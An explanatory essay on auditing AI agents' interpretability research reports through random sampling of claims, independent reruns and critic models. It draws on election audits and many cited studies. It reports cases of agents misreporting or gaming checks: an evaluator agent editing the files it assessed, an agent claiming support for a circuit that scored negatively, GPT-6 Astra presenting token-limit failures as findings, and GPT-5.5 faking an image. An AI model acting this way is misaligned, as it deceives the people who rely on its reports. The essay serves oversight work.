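Election audits can rely more heavily on random samples because an election result is a sum. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and count every ballot by hand if they never get it. Lindeman and Stark (2012) give sample sizes for audits that compare individual ballots with the machine's reading of them. If the auditors find no errors, they need 48 ballots when the margin is 10% of the ballots cast, 480 when it is 1%, and 2,400 when it is 0.2%. Wide margins need smaller samples because a few misread ballots wouldn't change the winner. Random sampling is less suited to load-bearing claims,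 since an error in just one can overturn the conclusion that rests on it.

### Sampling more where errors are likely

The 100 claims that are not load-bearing consist of 34 records, 42 causal claims, 17 role claims and 7 claims about completeness or generality. Agents often test role claims poorly, but a random sample of 39 would include fewer than seven of them on average. In stratified sampling, the reviewer splits the claims into groups and draws separately from each. The PCAOB notes that this can reduce the total sample if the items within each group are similar.

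The reviewer must then scale up each group's result separately. Suppose the reviewer checks 10 claims from each group and finds no errors among the records, one among the causal claims, and three among the role claims. The estimate is 0 + 4.2 + 5.1, or about 9 false claims among the 93 in those groups. Pooling the 30 checks would give about 12, because the reviewer checked a larger share of the role claims, where errors were most common.

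Importance-weighted sampling gives each claim its own chance of selection. Suppose 20 of the 100 claims look suspicious, perhaps because their numbers came from a script that crashed twice, and the reviewer makes each of them four times as likely to come up as an ordinary claim. To correct for this, each false claim found counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection:

estimated number of false claims = (1/n) × the sum of 1/qᵢ over the false claims drawn

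Here qᵢ is the chance of picking claim i on any one draw, with repeats allowed. It is 1/40 for a suspicious claim and 1/160 for an ordinary one. With 40 draws, a false suspicious claim adds 1 to the estimate each time it is drawn, and a false ordinary claim adds 4. Every claim needs some chance of being drawn, because no correction can account for errors in claims the reviewer could never have drawn.

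The suspicion scores can come from a model that the reviewer doesn't trust. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider an auditor whose AI system predicts how far each transaction is misstated. When the predictions are known to be accurate, the auditor samples transactions with probability proportional to their value times the predicted error. When their accuracy is unknown, the auditor samples by value alone and uses the predictions only to adjust the estimate. The adjustment shrinks if the predictions prove unrelated to the real errors. With poor predictions, the auditor has to check more transactions, but the confidence level still holds. In simulated accounts, sampling by value reduced the number of transactions to audit most clearly when a few large ones dominated. A reviewer could similarly weight claims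 by importance, although importance is harder to measure than dollar value.

*Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weights to cut the cost of having people rate automated explanations of neurons in vision networks. Raters see an explanation, such as "lizard", and mark the images that match it. The score is the correlation between those marks and the neuron's activation across all the images. Labelling a full set of 50,000 images for one explanation would cost about $600. A small uniform sample is cheap but often useless, because if one image in a thousand shows a lizard, 180 random images will include none 84% of the time.

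The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which images contain the concept. They favoured images that were likely to affect the correlation, but drew 20% uniformly at random so that any image could be chosen. This reduced the number of images needed about 13-fold.

Raters were also careless, giving wrong answers about 23% of the time. Suppose a concept appears in 5% of images, and two of three raters say they see it in a particular image. A majority vote would count it as present, but Bayes' rule, which also accounts for how rare the concept is, puts the probability at only 15%. If all three raters say they see it, the probability is 66%. Combining ratings with Bayes' rule cut the number needed per image to about a third.

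Oikarinen and colleagues report that the two methods together cut costs about 40-fold. A study of 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image, cost $2,160 instead of roughly $90,000. Even the best explanation method had an average correlation of only about 0.2. Using SigLIP's judgements without human raters gave an error only about 15% higher than the human study's.

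A reviewer of mechanism claims may not save as much. SigLIP can guess reasonably well whether a picture shows a lizard, but a cheap model may be much worse at guessing which role claims are false. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that choosing images by the neuron's activation alone also beat uniform sampling, though by less. For a claim that a head copies names, the equivalent fallback would be to favour sentences on which the head's output is unusually large, and then correct for having favoured them.

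### When to stop

Finding no false claims in a fixed sample of 59 from a long stream supports an error rate below 5%, and so does finding one in a fixed sample of 93. Suppose a reviewer plans 59 checks, finds one false claim, checks 34 more, finds them all true and accepts the stream. Either rule is sound alone, but a reviewer who extends the sample this way will accept a stream with a 5% error rate 7.5% of the time. Also accepting two false claims in 124 raises this to 9.3%.

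Sequential sampling avoids the problem with a rule that allows for repeated looks. Lindeman and Stark describe one for an election in which the winner reportedly received 60% of the vote. A score starts at 1. Each randomly drawn ballot for the winner multiplies it by 1.18, and each ballot for anyone else multiplies it by 0.82. The audit confirms the result when the score exceeds 9.9 and moves to a full hand count if it falls below 0.011. The audit can end after 14 ballots if all of them are for the winner, but it takes 120 on average if the reported share is correct.

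A similar rule works for claims. The score again starts at 1, and the reviewer multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, for each true claim and by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, for each false one. These factors compare an error rate of 1% with one of 5%. The reviewer accepts the stream when the score reaches 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the actual error rate is 5% or more. That takes 73 checks instead of 59 if every claim checked is true, but a false claim no longer ends the test; one raises the total to 113 checks.

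Confidence sequences are more flexible. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each check, with at least a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. *RiLACS* (2021) shows that election auditors can use confidence sequences to stop as soon as the interval confirms the result, or continue for extra assurance, without exceeding the risk limit. Shekhar and colleagues use the same idea for financial audits.

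Lindeman and Stark define the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit stops short of a full hand count when the reported election result is wrong. The limit holds only if officials do the full count when the evidence stays weak. For an agent's report, the equivalent of a full count is to check every remaining claim or reject the report. A reviewer who runs out of time halfway and accepts the report anyway can't claim 95% confidence.

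### Drawing the sample after the report is final

An agent that knew which 47 claims a reviewer would check could get those right and be careless with the other 73. This wouldn't require intent to deceive. If developers repeatedly selected agents whose reports passed a predictable check, they would favour agents that did well on the claims it covered.

Election officials prevent this by drawing the sample after they finish counting. According to the Colorado Department of State, counties finished counting the 2025 election on November 14, and the state held a public meeting on November 17 to choose a random seed. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025) describes how people at the meeting rolled 20 ten-sided dice to produce the seed, a 20-digit number that determined which ballots the software selected. Anyone with the seed and the open-source software can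 reproduce the selection. WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026) reported that Georgia began a record 20 audits in the same way in November 2026.

A reviewer can adapt the procedure to an agent's report:

1. Freeze the report and its trace, and store their hashes where the agent can't change them.
2. Split the report into numbered claims, mark the load-bearing ones, and write down the sampling plan and stopping rule.
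3. Roll dice to get a seed, and publish it with the code that turns it into claim numbers.
4. Check every claim drawn. If the evidence for one is missing, count it as false. PCAOB ordinarily treats items that auditors can't test as failures in the same way.

The second step has to come before the third, or the reviewer could divide the report differently to avoid an awkward claim. In Merced County, California, auditors posted the software's reading of all 7,120 ballots online before the draw so that nobody could alter it later. Four people each contributed two digits to the seed for the draw. The auditors then checked 198 ballots by hand, and all of them matched the software's reading.

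Picking claims by eye is not an adequate substitute for random selection. The PCAOB allows "haphazard" selection in some tests, but Lindeman and Stark reject arbitrary choices by officials because observers can't verify that the selection is fair. The stricter rule suits agents' reports better, since a reviewer in a hurry will tend to pick claims that are easy to test. Examples chosen by the agent are even weaker evidence. Shekhar and colleagues imagine someone who already knows which transactions are wrong and wants to convince an observer by revealing only a few. Even that person has to choose at random, because the observer would have reason to doubt a hand-picked selection.

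### Errors that a sample can miss

Sampling a report's claims can't reveal what the agent left out. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor looking for unrecorded sales has to start from the shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. Similarly, a reviewer can draw runs at random from the execution log and check whether the report accounts for each one. This could uncover failed experiments that the agent omitted, provided the log is complete.

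Suppose one script averages over the wrong sentences and makes 12 claims in a report false. The calculation for 47 checks still holds within that report, even though the errors are related, because the reviewer picks the claims at random. But finding no errors in 59 claims from one report reveals little about the agent's next report, which could rely on a new faulty script. To show that fewer than 5% of an agent's reports contain such a bug, a reviewer would need to check 59 reports and find no such bug.

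Shared bugs also make the figure of 74 checks unreliable, because it assumes that each check has an independent 80% chance of catching an error. If the reviewer's method can't detect one bug in five, and all the false claims in a report come from a single bug, the reviewer has a 20% chance of missing all of them, however many claims they check.

The same problem arises when reviewers rely on several methods. PCAOB lets auditors accept more sampling risk if other tests would also catch errors. If an automatic check misses serious errors 30% of the time, an overall risk of 5% allows a sampling risk of 0.05/0.30, or about 17%, which reduces the number of checks from 59 to 35. That reduction is justified only if the two methods tend to miss different errors. For example, searching the logs and replaying the code would both miss a badly chosen average.

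Reviewers can learn more from the same number of checks by spreading them over many experiments. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as all the ballots from 100 randomly chosen precincts. Likewise, checking one claim from each of 12 scripts will usually reveal more than checking 12 claims from one script. When a claim turns out to be false, the reviewer should find the cause and check everything else that depends on it. An invented result calls for a wider search than a typo, because it casts doubt even on claims that share no code with it.

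The report's main conclusion may be unsupported even if few of its claims are wrong. If each of the 20 claims it depends on independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 36%. Even if all 20 are true, they may not justify the conclusion. For example, the agent might conclude that the circuit is the model's only way of choosing the name after testing only a few alternatives.

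## Repeating the whole analysis independently

Every check so far starts from something the agent chose, such as its code, its list of heads or its wording. In an independent rerun, a new analyst (a person or an agent) starts from the question and works through the whole problem without having seen the original conclusions. The analyst has to make the decisions behind the code again, whereas a replay only runs the saved code.

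A rerun tests different things depending on what the new analyst receives. An analyst given the plan and the code can show whether they are enough to reproduce the reported result. If the analyst has only the question, the network and the data, they will choose different sentences or a different kind of ablation, and can show whether the conclusion still holds with those choices.

### What written instructions leave out

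In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to reproduce 72 published coefficients from a study of immigration and support for social policy. With the original code, both agents matched the published numbers. With only a description of the methods, they exactly matched at most about 1% of the coefficients, although Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%. When the agents were also given the model specification and the published results, Codex exactly matched 39%, while Claude Code still matched less than 1%.

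The team traced most of the persistent errors it inspected to four choices that neither the original paper nor its supplement mentioned. One was how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the income data. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) calls such a choice a silent decision, meaning one that is in the code but not in the write-up. In an interpretability report, silent decisions might include which sentences the agent averaged over, how it handled names that split into two tokens, and how large an effect a head needed to count as part of the circuit.

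Some unreported decisions make no difference to the result. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI analysts the written specification of one human team that had studied whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. The analysts filled the gaps in the specification in different ways, but their estimates clustered around the team's original figure. A reviewer can therefore rerun an analysis several times to see whether the gaps in a report matter. If the results vary widely, the reviewer can look for the choice that accounts for the differences and ask the agent to justify it.

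### Setting up the rerun

1. Write down what will count as agreement, separately for the numbers, the list of components and the conclusion.
2. Prepare the material. To test the instructions, supply the plan, the code and the guide to running it, but remove the report, the results files and any outputs saved in the notebooks. To test the conclusion, supply only the question, the network and the data.
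3. Open a fresh session with no memory of the first one, and switch off web search so that an agent can't look up a published answer.
4. Word the task neutrally. "Which heads help the model choose the name?" is better than "Confirm that these heads choose the name."
5. Have the new analyst finish and freeze a report before anyone compares results.
6. Give both reports to someone who carried out neither analysis.
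7. Repeat the rerun at least twice more, and keep every result.

Bai and colleagues allow numbers to differ by up to 5%. They also check whether the two conclusions match and whether the new report contains anything the supplied material doesn't support. An analyst who answers from memory may fail that last check even if the answer is right.

Lists of components need a different measure, because two lists will overlap somewhat by chance. If two runs each picked 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at random, they would share 26 × 26 / 144, or about five, on average. Sharing 20 would be strong agreement. The Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number on either list, would then be 20/32, or about 0.63. The runs would still disagree about 12 heads, and the reviewer should check whether any claim essential to the paper's conclusion depends on one of them.

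### Thirty research outputs and one checklist

Bai and colleagues built a rerun into MechEvalAgent, an evaluation agent that runs on Claude Code, and tried it on 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. Agents had produced 20 of these: ten attempts to replicate published findings, such as the IOI circuit, and ten answers to open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers.

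The pass-or-fail checklist covered coherence (whether the conclusions match the results and the work follows the plan), reproducibility (whether the code runs and a rerun gives the same results) and generalizability (whether the finding holds for a new input or model). The same model did the rerun in a fresh session with the plan and code but not the report, and a separate agent compared the results. Human experts then followed the same instructions, which included reproducing the work, and filled in the same checklist.

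| Type of output | Human time | Agent time | Agreement between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' replications of published work | 1.0 hour | Under 30 minutes | 86.4% |
| Agents' answers to open questions | 2.3 hours | Under 30 minutes | 80.5% |
| Human-written repositories | 3.35 hours | About an hour | 80.5% |

The experts averaged 2.2 hours per output, while a reviewer would need a working week to test all 50 causal claims in the invented report. The checklist is quicker because it involves checking whether the main results hold up, not testing each head separately.

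The experts found 87 faults. MechEvalAgent found 67 of them and another 51 that the experts had missed. For example, in a study of how a model handles unanswerable questions, it found that ablating the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components, which contradicts the claim that the circuit is important. The expert had noted only that the justification was insufficient. In all three of its runs, MechEvalAgent also found the discrepancy in the acronym study whose correlation came from the first 20 examples, where the expert had reported no problem.

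Finding the 20 faults that only people caught often required understanding what a claim covered. In a study of multilingual instructions, an agent reported that one neuron had a support value of +0.13. An expert noticed that this value came from the translation task alone, although the report presented it as an average over the full task.

A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations can roughly estimate how many faults nobody found. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the faults that the experts found. If it caught 77% of all faults, the 118 it found would imply a total of about 153. Together, the experts and the agent found 138 different faults, so they would have missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because both followed the same checklist and were likely to overlook the same things.

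The evaluator agreed with the experts much less often when it could not run the code. Bai and colleagues tested one version that saw only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. Each version agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time and marked too many items as failed.

Chance could account for much of the full system's agreement of more than 80%, because most items passed. Two reviewers who each passed three-quarters of the items at random would agree about 63% of the time. Much of the disagreement came from one item, on whether the code repeated itself unnecessarily, where the agent and the experts agreed in only 30% to 40% of cases. Some of the 51 extra faults may therefore be matters of taste. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, but these failures include crashes that the research agent fixed a moment later.

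The comparison includes limited evidence from human experts. All three experts helped write the paper, and only one of them examined each output, so the study can't show how often two experts would have agreed. They also rated their own tool's explanations, at more than 4.7 out of 5. MechEvalAgent sometimes changed code it had been told to copy exactly, and in early tests it edited the files it was evaluating. It also tended to pass an item when the checklist was unclear, so the team ran each evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed in all three runs.

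Suppose a single run wrongly passes a faulty item 30% of the time. If three runs err independently, all three will pass it only 2.7% of the time. But if the model misreads the checklist the same way each time, three runs are no better than one. Agreement with the experts rose to 89.4% when a majority vote replaced the rule that all three runs must pass an item, so the stricter rule had also failed some items the experts considered sound.

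### How much runs differ

Haklay and colleagues measured how much an agent's runs varied on six published circuits: two for the IOI task in different models, and one each for comparing years, completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which box holds an object. Their agent analysed every component three times, and the language model then sorted each set of descriptions into groups five times, giving 15 groupings per circuit.

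The published groupings are an imperfect standard for comparison because their labels can be wrong or incomplete. In the box-tracking circuit, for example, the original researchers said that several heads fetch the correct object, but those heads did not do so consistently in a test on 500 examples. Haklay and colleagues therefore designed a swap test that does not rely on published labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions.

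They exchanged the weights that control where a head attends (its KQ circuit) separately from those that control what it passes on (its OV circuit). The distance between two heads is

distance = ½ × (√JSD after the KQ swap + √JSD after the OV swap)

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, and is zero if they haven't changed. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score captures this for each head:

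silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.20 and b = 0.25 scores 0.2. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The team tested five of the six circuits this way and averaged the scores over all the heads in each.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's average, with spread between runs | Agent's best run |
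|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 ± 0.09 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 ± 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 ± 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 ± 0.02 | −0.09 |

On acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored almost twice as high as the published one, but the agent's average score across runs was slightly below zero. Someone who read only one report could have seen either a better account than the human researchers' or one with little structure. On box tracking, all the runs scored badly and hardly varied, so consistency between runs did not indicate quality.

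The swap test can help a reviewer choose between runs that disagree, but it shows only which heads are interchangeable, not what they do. For four of the five circuits, higher swap-test scores went with closer agreement with the published groups, but for the Pythia circuit the two were almost unrelated.

Running the model with less randomness doesn't remove the variation. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six language models write code for the same analysis of government appointments, ten times at each setting, for 480 attempts in all. Results differed between attempts even at temperature zero, where a model should nearly always choose its most probable next token. Much of the variation came from how the models prepared the data, such as how they broke ties when sorting records or handled missing values. These models wrote their code in one go, so agents that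 can inspect and correct their work might vary less. Cui and Alexander recommend several independent runs, using models from at least two providers.

### Sound analyses that disagree

Runs can also reach opposite conclusions without an obvious mistake. Bertran and colleagues ran AI analysts 4,946 times on three datasets, fixing the hypothesis and the quantity to estimate for each dataset. An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts passed 67% of the runs, and even those often reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical instructions and instructions to search hard for confirmation.

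Telling an AI agent what it believes can be enough to change the result of its analysis. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) told agents to analyse data rigorously and varied only a short paragraph describing the agent's prior opinion. Agents with a favourable view of immigration tended to find that it raises support for the welfare state, and agents with an unfavourable view tended to find the opposite. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, but diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose what to report.

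Across four research questions, 86% of the 160 reports passed an AI review for major errors. Human experts examined 40 of the reports, and a majority of the experts passed 78% of those 40. Both the AI and the experts judged summaries of the chosen analysis and could not see the other 99 analyses.

Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the analyses that someone might reasonably have run. For a reported result t, their m-value is

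m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

Suppose a reviewer runs the 24 versions of an ablation test and finds that the agent's version gives the highest faithfulness. The m-value is 2 × 1/24, or about 0.08. A small m-value shows that a result is extreme, not that it is wrong. If most of the 24 versions remove the wrong information from the network, a sound version could be the outlier. Miao and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only analyses that pass a review for major errors, so the m-value's reliability depends on how well that review catches them.

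Agents make this kind of comparison affordable. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, and the full set of analyses for the immigration question cost about $100. Reading the results is harder, and Balaji and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is now organising analyses rather than producing them.

A reviewer also has to compare the conclusions separately from the numbers. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each of their two agents on the immigration question 20 times with neutral instructions and 20 times with instructions to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but it declared support for the hypothesis in 18 runs instead of 2, mostly by leaving out any rule for what would count as support. It quoted a rule set in advance in ten of its conclusions under the neutral instructions, but in only two under the others. Codex changed much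 less, from 3 runs to 5. If the reviewer of a circuit fixes in advance what "strongly supports" requires, a new analyst has less room to choose a conclusion after seeing the scores.

### When the runs share a memory

Agreement between runs is good evidence only if a false conclusion would be unlikely to come up twice. Suppose a reviewer thinks a conclusion has a 50% chance of being true, and expects a rerun to reach it 80% of the time if it is true. If a rerun would reach it only 10% of the time when it is false, one agreeing rerun raises the probability that it is true to 89%. If a shared habit or memory would produce the same false conclusion 60% of the time, agreement raises the probability only to 57%. Further reruns with the same habit would add very little.

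Language models have been trained on many of the papers that describe famous circuits. Claude Opus 4.1 recited the IOI circuit for Haklay and colleagues, correctly listing the three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads by number. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers in their study, also recalled much of the circuit. Two runs of either model could therefore agree because both drew on the same paper.

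It is hard to tell from a report whether Claude relied on its memory of the published answer. Claude never mentioned during its analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's terminology. They also contained errors, even though Claude could recite the published answer. On the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it did not recognise the task, but it could still guess an explanation broadly like the published one. Circuits for simple tasks have only a few plausible explanations, so two runs can agree through good guesses alone.

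Bai and colleagues suspect that one of their research agents was also remembering the published conclusion when it claimed strong support for the IOI hypothesis from a circuit that scored −4.2%. The agent had carried out all five steps of its plan, so it would have passed a check for missing steps. If it was relying on memory, a rerun by the same model could easily have made the same claim. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues likewise found AI analysts that recalled published findings about the soccer referees instead of analysing the data.

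When Haklay and colleagues scrambled their agent's experimental results on the IOI circuit, they varied the amount of noise. They shuffled each result, for instance by assigning the probabilities to the wrong tokens, and mixed the shuffled version with the real one:

result shown to the agent = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the agent saw the real results, and at α = 1 it saw only shuffled ones. Accuracy changed little up to α = 0.7 and then fell substantially. The fall shows that the agent was using its experiments. It may have stayed accurate up to α = 0.7 by recognising the real pattern through the noise, or by using its memory to fill in what the noise hid.

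The team also tried a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and explained them in one step. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those from the agent that designed its own experiments. Agreement between the two systems would add little evidence for an explanation, because both used the same model.

The best protection is a question whose answer nobody has published. Khan and colleagues left the two IOI networks out of their benchmark for this reason. A reviewer who has to check a report on a famous circuit has other options:

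- Ask the model what it knows about the circuit before giving it any tools, and save the answer. If the rerun reproduces that answer, the match adds little.
- Renumber the heads. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order is arbitrary and a reviewer can shuffle it without changing what the model does. An agent that investigates will find the name movers under their new numbers, but one that recites the paper will still name heads 6 and 9 in layer 9. This doesn't stop an agent from looking for roles that it remembers.
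- Look for shared mistakes. Claude's list of duplicate-token heads included two that the published circuit doesn't put in that group. If two reports both made that mistake, memory would be a more likely explanation than their experiments.

Rerunning an analysis with a different model helps only if the two models don't make the same choices. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the analysis decisions of their two agents and of human research teams. The typical Jaccard similarity between a Claude Code analysis and a Codex analysis was 0.55, whereas human analyses had a similarity of 0.38 with Claude Code's and 0.45 with Codex's. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set of analyses with a model from another company, the m-values of the human results kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. They take this as a sign that the method measures something about the question and the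 data. The agreement could partly reflect tendencies that the two models share, and comparing models can't separate these explanations.

Suppose the agent in the invented report made the mistake of averaging over ordinary IOI sentences for its ablations. A rerun that starts from only the question might average over sentences with three different names instead and get different results, which would lead the reviewer to the mistake. But if models usually choose ordinary sentences, ten reruns could all agree on the wrong circuit. The reviewer would then find the mistake only by asking what information the average preserves.

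## Having a second language model criticise the report

A reviewer can use a second language model to find questions they didn't think to ask, such as what an average preserves. A critic is a model that looks for faults in an agent's report, code or trace. It returns a list of objections within minutes, but some will be wrong, and a person has to settle each one. A critic is worth using if it finds enough real faults to justify the time people spend on mistaken objections.

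### Four ways to use a critic

The simplest critic reads only the finished report. The reviewer gives it the text, asks for errors and looks up the evidence behind each objection. It can catch a sentence that contradicts a table, or a very low score described as "strongly supports". The request should be limited to finding errors. *FLAWS* (2025) cites work by Liu and Shah in which models did badly at finding flaws when asked for a general review of a paper, and better when asked only for errors.

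A report may leave out which sentences the agent averaged over, so the critic needs the code and logs to catch a bad selection. It can then compare each claim with the lines of code and log entries behind it, and the reviewer can require a file and line number for every objection. MechEvalAgent is an elaborate critic of this kind that also reran the experiments. When Luo and colleagues gave their checker the logs and code, it caught more faults and raised fewer false alarms.

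A critic can also watch the agent while it works. Goodfire connects one to Claude Code through hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set points in a session. If the agent is about to replace missing data with synthetic data, the critic can step in before later experiments depend on the synthetic data. Goodfire's researchers can also chat with a critic about a session that is still running, and in one case GPT-5 read the transcript and found an error in experiment code written by Claude Sonnet 4. These are examples rather than measurements. An agent that receives objections as it works could learn to reword a claim instead of repairing the experiment, so the trace should include the critic's messages.

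In a debate, the critic model makes one objection, the author model answers with evidence from the trace, the critic responds, and a person reads the exchange and decides. Suppose the critic objects that the ablations in the invented report used an average over ordinary IOI sentences. The author might answer that this average is standard, and the critic might respond that it keeps the information that one name occurs twice. The person then has to settle one question about the average, which is easier than searching the whole report for mistakes.

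The human times below are rough estimates for the invented report. They include time spent on false alarms and assume ten objections from each of the first two critics.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Critic reads the report | Finds the evidence for each objection, at 15 minutes each | 2.5 hours |
| Critic reads code and trace | Sets up access, then checks the cited lines, at 8 minutes each | Under 2 hours |
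| Critic watches the run | Answers about five interruptions | About an hour, at unplanned moments |
| Debate on three load-bearing claims | Reads each exchange and looks up the disputed evidence | Under 2 hours |

### Faults found and faults invented

OpenAI researchers tested model-written criticism well before agents were running experiments. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries, and those who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) tested critiques of computer code. For naturally occurring bugs in model-written code, raters preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The model critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many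 bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

Later critic models have checked whole research papers. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a figure that doesn't match the text. The model then rechecked each mistake and discarded doubtful ones. In 60 published AI papers, the checker reported 316 mistakes, and people confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). To measure what it missed, the team put 90 mistakes into copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of these mistakes.

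If a person needs 15 minutes to settle each objection, the 53 false ones would take about 13 minutes per paper, and each confirmed mistake would take 18 minutes. The time per confirmed mistake rises steeply when most objections are wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) recounts how AI-written reports flooded the programme that paid people for finding security bugs in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Fewer than 5% of the reports proved genuine, and the programme closed. At 15 minutes per report, each real bug would have taken more than five hours to find.

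A reviewer who reads only the objections that the critic marks as serious might save time but miss important mistakes. In the study by Bianchi and colleagues, people classed 86 of the confirmed mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning that they could change a result or mislead a reader. The checker had marked only 62 of those 86 as serious, so a reviewer who read only the marked objections would have missed more than a quarter of them.

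The rate of invented faults also varies widely between systems. *PRISM* (2026) compared AI reviewers of papers with human ones. The AI system Reviewer2 found 64% of a pooled set of critical flaws, compared with 31% for human reviews. About 3.6% of the flaws Reviewer2 raised were invented, compared with about 16.2% for another system, CycleReviewer. Both rates are minimums, because the model that checked the flaws tended not to reject them, especially generic ones. A generic criticism such as "The evaluation could be more thorough" is hard to refute for any report and gives the person checking it nothing to test.

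Errors in the design of an experiment are harder to measure, and Bianchi and colleagues told their checker to ignore them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes one such error at the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. The finding would match the logs exactly, so a critic would have to suspect the token limit to catch the error. The quickest way to check is to rerun the experiment with a higher limit.

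Some critics can't carry out such a test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a case where GPT-5.5 faked an image of a 3D design. To detect the fake, a judge had to open the project file and inspect the geometry. A model that can't reliably operate the design software won't do this. Similarly, a critic that struggles to write ablation code can comment on how a mechanism claim's ablation is described, but can't find out what happens when the average changes.

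### Debate and its limits

The best-known evidence for debate comes from reading comprehension. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The models could quote the story, and the system marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

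*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with models as judges. Judges did better with debate than when a single model argued for an answer it had been assigned. Debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, such as mathematics, the results were mixed.

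Debates about a circuit resemble both kinds of task. When the question is what the agent ran, the trace is like the hidden story, and genuine quotations from it can settle the question. But if the agent never ran the right experiment, no passage in the trace can establish what an attention head does. The two models can then only argue about what the result would probably be, and the judge may side with whichever model argues better.

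Debate also depends on somebody raising the objection. *Refute-or-Promote* reports an extreme case from 2026, in which more than 80 agents reviewed a supposed security flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All of them endorsed the claim, including those explicitly told to attack it, but a single test on the software showed that the flaw did not exist. Having more reviewers had made the claim look better supported without adding evidence.

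### Why a second model misses the same fault

One reason is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own work. Cognitive Bleed's *AI Research Briefs* reports a 2025 study by Laurito and colleagues in which GPT-4 chose between texts by models and by people. It preferred model-written product descriptions in 87% to 88% of cases and model-written scientific abstracts in 77%. That alone doesn't prove bias, because the model-written texts might have been better.

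Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A critic that prefers model-written text could therefore approve a report that a person would send back.

A critic with no such preference can still make the same mistakes as the author. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, matched on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection. Models with different names may therefore be the same model underneath.

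Models from the same company shared more errors, but accuracy mattered more in these data, and the most accurate models shared the most errors. Shared training data is a likely cause. If most ablation scripts on the internet average over ordinary task sentences, two models trained on them may both treat that average as standard. This is an inference, because the comparison covered companies, designs and sizes but not training texts.

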